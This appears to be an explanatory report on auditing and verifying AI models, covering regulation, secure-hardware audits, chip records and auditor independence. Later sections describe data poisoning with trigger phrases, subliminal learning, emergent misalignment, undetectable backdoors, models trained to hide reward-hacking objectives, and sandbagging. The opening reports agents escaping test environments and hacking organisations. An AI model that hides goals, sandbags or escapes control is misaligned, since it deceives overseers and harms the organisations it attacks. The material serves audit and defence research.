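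In its best-known use of its powers so far, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about AI agents that had broken out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. The request did not concern training data or prompts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

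Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act exempts research. A broad reading of that exemption could also make it harder for the Commission to ask about training runs before a model's release.

### The American accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI.

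The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

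None of these commitments mentions training data, system prompts or changes to running models. Safety filters would presumably count as technical controls, so an auditor might check them. An auditor could also ask SpaceX whether xAI's public repository matches Grok's live prompt, but the commitments don't require it. Quantization and hidden advertising may not count as safety matters.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. It objected that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. This objection applies to the deadline for auditors, which a company could meet by commissioning a narrow review and keeping the result private.

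### Government evaluators inside companies

A proposed American law, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would put government staff inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December it had become a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

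The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to ask about its data and prompts. But tests before release can't cover a prompt that the company edits a week later, so the evaluators would also need to monitor the running service. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the law passed, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, they wouldn't apply until the second half of 2028.

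### Audits inside secure hardware

An auditor may want to test a secret model with secret questions. The company doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, since the company could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by running the test in a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into:

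1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will score the answers.
2. The protected machine starts from public software, creates an encryption key and signs an attestation covering both.
3. The company and the auditor check the attestation. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The machine runs the test and releases only a total score.
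5. It signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a transparency log.
6. Later, a user's question goes to another protected machine, which checks that it has loaded the model with that hash. The user gets a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model.

The last step makes the process useful to customers, because an ordinary audit report doesn't show that the audited model is the one answering them. The process doesn't reveal the training data, though, and it covers a hidden system prompt only if the machine hashes that too.

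Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used it to test a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. The model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU, mostly because of the lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could process.

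That gap matters because the system lets a company audit a smaller, quantized copy and then serve the full model. An attestation proves that the copy came from the original, but the two can behave differently, so a user would be relying on a score measured on a slightly different model.

The prototype is also slow because Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

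| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPU, unprotected | $0.12 |
| Ordinary processor, unprotected | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, protected | $5.80 |

Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times for the extra cost over a GPU applies to the unprotected processor. With protection, the extra cost is about 48 times. They expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce this to about five times. The small slowdown measured on Nvidia's H100 suggests that it could be even lower for a model that fits on one chip.

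Everyone involved must trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

At least one trial has involved a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined tested a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on H100 chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

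### Checking training runs through chip records

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to enforce rules on large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Such a rule might limit a run's size or ban certain training data. The proposal has four parts:

- Each AI chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory, in a log that its owner can't alter.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints.
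- Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips. The developer must match each hash to a transcript, and the inspectors check that the transcript is genuine and follows the rules.
- Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train a large model on hidden ones.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run that leaves a record on each. If inspectors check 500 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is about

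$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7%. If the run used only 100 chips, the chance would be about 61%. The method therefore suits large runs, which are the ones Shavit wanted to regulate. It wouldn't reveal what system prompt a company later gave the model.

Researchers have made the most progress on the transcripts. Shavit helped develop the proof of training data that Choi and colleagues tested later in 2023, and Liu and Sharma's recorder followed in 2026. The chips are much further behind, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that they are six to ten years away.

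Tracking chips is also difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a chip maker can lose track of its own products, inspectors would struggle to build a complete register of chips.

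### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues think payment should never depend on the result, but acknowledge that this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They also propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

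Some of the usual rules would be hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each. Many AI experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs.

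They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors. Under the accord, six companies are due to have hired their own auditors by then. Government evaluators would avoid this conflict of interest but could face political pressure.

### What if the model changes after the audit?

An audit of GPT-4o on 23 April 2025 would have been out of date within two days, because OpenAI then released an update that made the model sycophantic.

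Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors might review management once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use software to monitor the running service continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if one of them changed significantly.

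It is hard to decide which changes count as significant, and there is no agreed standard yet. Treating every prompt edit as significant would leave auditors reviewing many trivial changes, but small edits can matter, as Anthropic found with the word limit in Claude Code's prompt. The hardware audits of Schnabl and colleagues avoid this judgement by tying each score to a hash of the weights, so any change to the weights requires a new audit, even a bug fix.

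### Keeping the company's secrets

Companies worry that auditors will leak their weights, data or methods. Casper and colleagues think the right precautions could reduce this risk to about that of leaks by a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. For example, auditors could work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.

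A company can also give auditors a mock model and dataset on which to develop their tests, then run those tests on the real ones itself. This protects the company well, but auditors have to trust it to run the tests honestly. Secure hardware could provide evidence that it did.

Confidential audits also limit what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and everyone else a summary or redacted version. A user might learn that a chatbot's hidden prompt matches the company's description of it without seeing the prompt. That would be better than the company's word alone, provided the summary made clear what the auditor had not been allowed to examine. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against it, as financial auditors do.

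## Does a fully verified model deserve trust?

Verification alone isn't enough reason to trust a model. A complete data list, a public prompt and matching weights show what went into a model and which model is answering, but not how it will behave. Even if the shoe shop's assistant passed every check in the previous sections, a few poisoned documents, harmless-looking data or poorly chosen training settings could still make it behave badly. Verification would make such problems easier to investigate.

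### A few hundred documents

A poisoned document is one that somebody plants in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

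They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, while 100 weren't enough. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was

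$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The team chose gibberish, a fairly mild misbehaviour, because it is easy to measure before a model has learned to chat. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

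Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some reason to hope it doesn't. In its experiments, comments planted in public discussions made models favour one of two options. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Those models are tiny by current standards, though, and a general preference may fade more easily than a response to a rare trigger.

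A complete data list would include all 250 poisoned documents, but an auditor would probably not notice them. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the experiment was trained on about 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

### Data that looks harmless

A page of gibberish would at least look odd to an auditor who came across it, but the training data in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, contains nothing odd to find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the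 rest. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

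Feng and colleagues agree that the training method matters but reject the idea that the effect is an artifact. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that prefers cats, a student model named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time with full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, that add-on has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with so few adjustable numbers learns the simplest change that explains the lists, which is a preference for cats. Full fine-tuning can also pass on the preference but needs far more data, which is only limited comfort because large developers have far more.

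The effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preference from its faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

An auditor could therefore read every training example without finding the problem. Knowing which model wrote the examples would be more useful, because the auditor could then test that model for unwanted traits. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names only some of the models that produced its synthetic data.

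Testing each dataset separately can also miss a problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

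Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which a simplified version can illustrate. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can only learn that their effects add up to the trait:

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{name}} = 1$$

If training assigns a weight of 0.9 to the task and 0.1 to the name, an ordinary question from Michael scores only 0.1, and the student answers in English. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so training on them pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ to 0 and therefore $w_{\text{name}}$ to 1, which makes the name alone enough to trigger the trait.

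Two datasets can each pass an audit and still produce a backdoor together. Schemes that certify each ingredient of a model separately can miss this, which is a good reason to record exactly which data the developer combined.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

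An auditor might reasonably have expected that training a model on insecure code would make it write insecure code. The list of training data would have been accurate, but the auditor wouldn't have predicted from it that the model would also praise dictators.

The effect is less common than the early reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also point out that the original study's best-known result, a 20% misalignment rate, came from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

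*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of training data, since other researchers have found stronger effects from bad medical advice than from insecure code. Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that one DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps but did not yet show significant broad misbehaviour. It became misaligned as training continued. Two developers could therefore publish the same data list and release models that behave very differently, so a record also needs the training settings.

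Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, many of them lists or maths questions. They chose examples that would push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Attempts to get around the model's safeguards then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

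### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some simple models, an auditor with all the weights and training data still couldn't find a well-made backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

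A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives almost the same results for an honestly trained model $h$ and a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$:

$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D = 1$ means the test raises an alarm, and $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models would catch only about 5% of backdoored ones. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time becomes impractical as the model grows, such as trying every possible key.

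The theorem covers any classifier if the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model contains an extra part that responds only to inputs carrying a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. An auditor who could read the weights might notice this part but couldn't find an input that activates it.

Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible for two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. One involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

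In these designs, the dishonest trainer uses the declared data and follows the declared algorithm, but tampers with the supposedly random numbers. A record of the data would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or the trainer could prove they were chosen properly. The committed seed in Choi and colleagues' proof of training data should also help, since it leaves the developer very little choice over the starting weights.

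The theorem doesn't show that today's chatbots contain such backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some deeper networks, but only those whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, which generally isn't how language models are built. Other researchers have designed hidden backdoors for some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

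Backdoors that enter only through poisoned examples can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a model can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too. The defender still has to obtain examples and know which ones contain the trigger. A complete training record would include the attacker's examples but wouldn't identify them.

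### What a record is still good for

A complete record helps most after somebody notices a problem. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant produces gibberish whenever a customer mentions a certain order code. Investigators with the training data could search it for the code, find the 250 documents among 260 million, and see where each one came from. Otherwise, they could only experiment with prompts.

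They could then work out whether a stranger had planted the documents on a public website, a contractor had slipped them in, or the developer had added them. When someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, the public had only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorised. A signed record of who added what would give a court or regulator better evidence than the company's word.

A complete record also makes secret poisoning riskier, because anyone who poisons the model has to leave the poisoned documents in the record, where investigators can find them years later. If the record can have gaps, the developer can leave those documents out.

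Software can narrow the search when there is no obvious phrase to look for. Reddy and colleagues score each training example by how closely the direction in which it would push the model's weights matches the direction of the harmful answers. They tested this on models with emergent misalignment by comparing insecure code with similar but secure code. The insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of random pairs for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. At the lower rate, an investigator would waste a lot of time on examples that didn't cause the problem.

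The same method can help before training. Reddy and colleagues removed the most suspicious 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to one automated attack and largely kept their abilities.

All this requires the developer to keep the data. A published hash stops a developer from secretly substituting different documents after an incident, but if the developer deletes the originals, investigators can't learn much from the hash. Rules on verification would need to set how long developers must keep their data, or require them to leave a copy with an independent party.

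### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal it had planted in a model (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The company had trained the model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access investigated, and three found the goal.

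That result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the value of the training data from differences in skill or other kinds of access. A later copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what the data adds. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws, for example by recommending films or quoting the populations of countries when nobody had asked. Finally, they trained it not to admit this.

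The researchers almost always failed to expose the model's goal through conversation. But they found a pattern in its activations that appeared both when it exploited a flaw and when it processed the training documents about those flaws. An auditor who saw only the model's answers might have noticed an odd tendency to recommend films. An auditor who also had the documents would have learned what that habit had in common with the others.

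The original audit also used training data in this way, because its tool for reading the model's activations had been trained on the planted documents. The replication's tool had not been trained on them and still found the pattern, but the researchers don't know whether it would have led an audit team to the goal.

This test probably makes training data look more useful than it usually is, because the documents described the planted behaviour in plain English. A real developer's data is unlikely to include an explanation of the model's faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours. The investigator, which didn't have the training data, succeeded much more often on models trained on descriptions of the behaviour than on those trained on demonstrations of it. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary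 chat interface and in 58% with the best extra tool.

Auditors did much worse in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with other researchers (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The auditors could examine the weights but didn't know how the other team had trained the models. After 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

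According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, their first report called one of the underperforming models "the only model that should be deployed". The training records would probably have prevented that mistake, because the other team had trained the models to imitate a weaker one unless a password appeared in the prompt. Examples with and without the password would have looked suspicious next to each other.

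### Can ordinary users use these records?

People can read a published system prompt directly, because it is short and written in ordinary language. Users of X spotted the line in Grok's prompt about Elon Musk and Donald Trump without special tools. A training dataset is far too large to read. At 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 34,000 years to get through OLMo 3's six trillion tokens.

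Users can still search open data for things such as their own book or address, but looking for the cause of a model's behaviour requires specialists. Reddy and colleagues' software processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour, but it needed eight H100 chips and people who could interpret the results. If a model acquired a trait through subliminal learning, an ordinary reader couldn't see the cause in the data, however much time they had.

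Most people will therefore have to rely on experts to judge the records, and on software to check that the model they are using is the one the experts judged. WhatsApp already checks a server's attestation on the user's phone without asking the user to read it. An app could similarly compare a model's hash and prompt with those in an audit report and warn the user if they differ.

If a verification result appeared as a green tick and the word "verified", many people would think the model's answers were safe or correct. A message such as "This is the version that these auditors tested in October, and they did not examine its training data" is less catchy, but it makes clear what the check established and whose judgement users are relying on.
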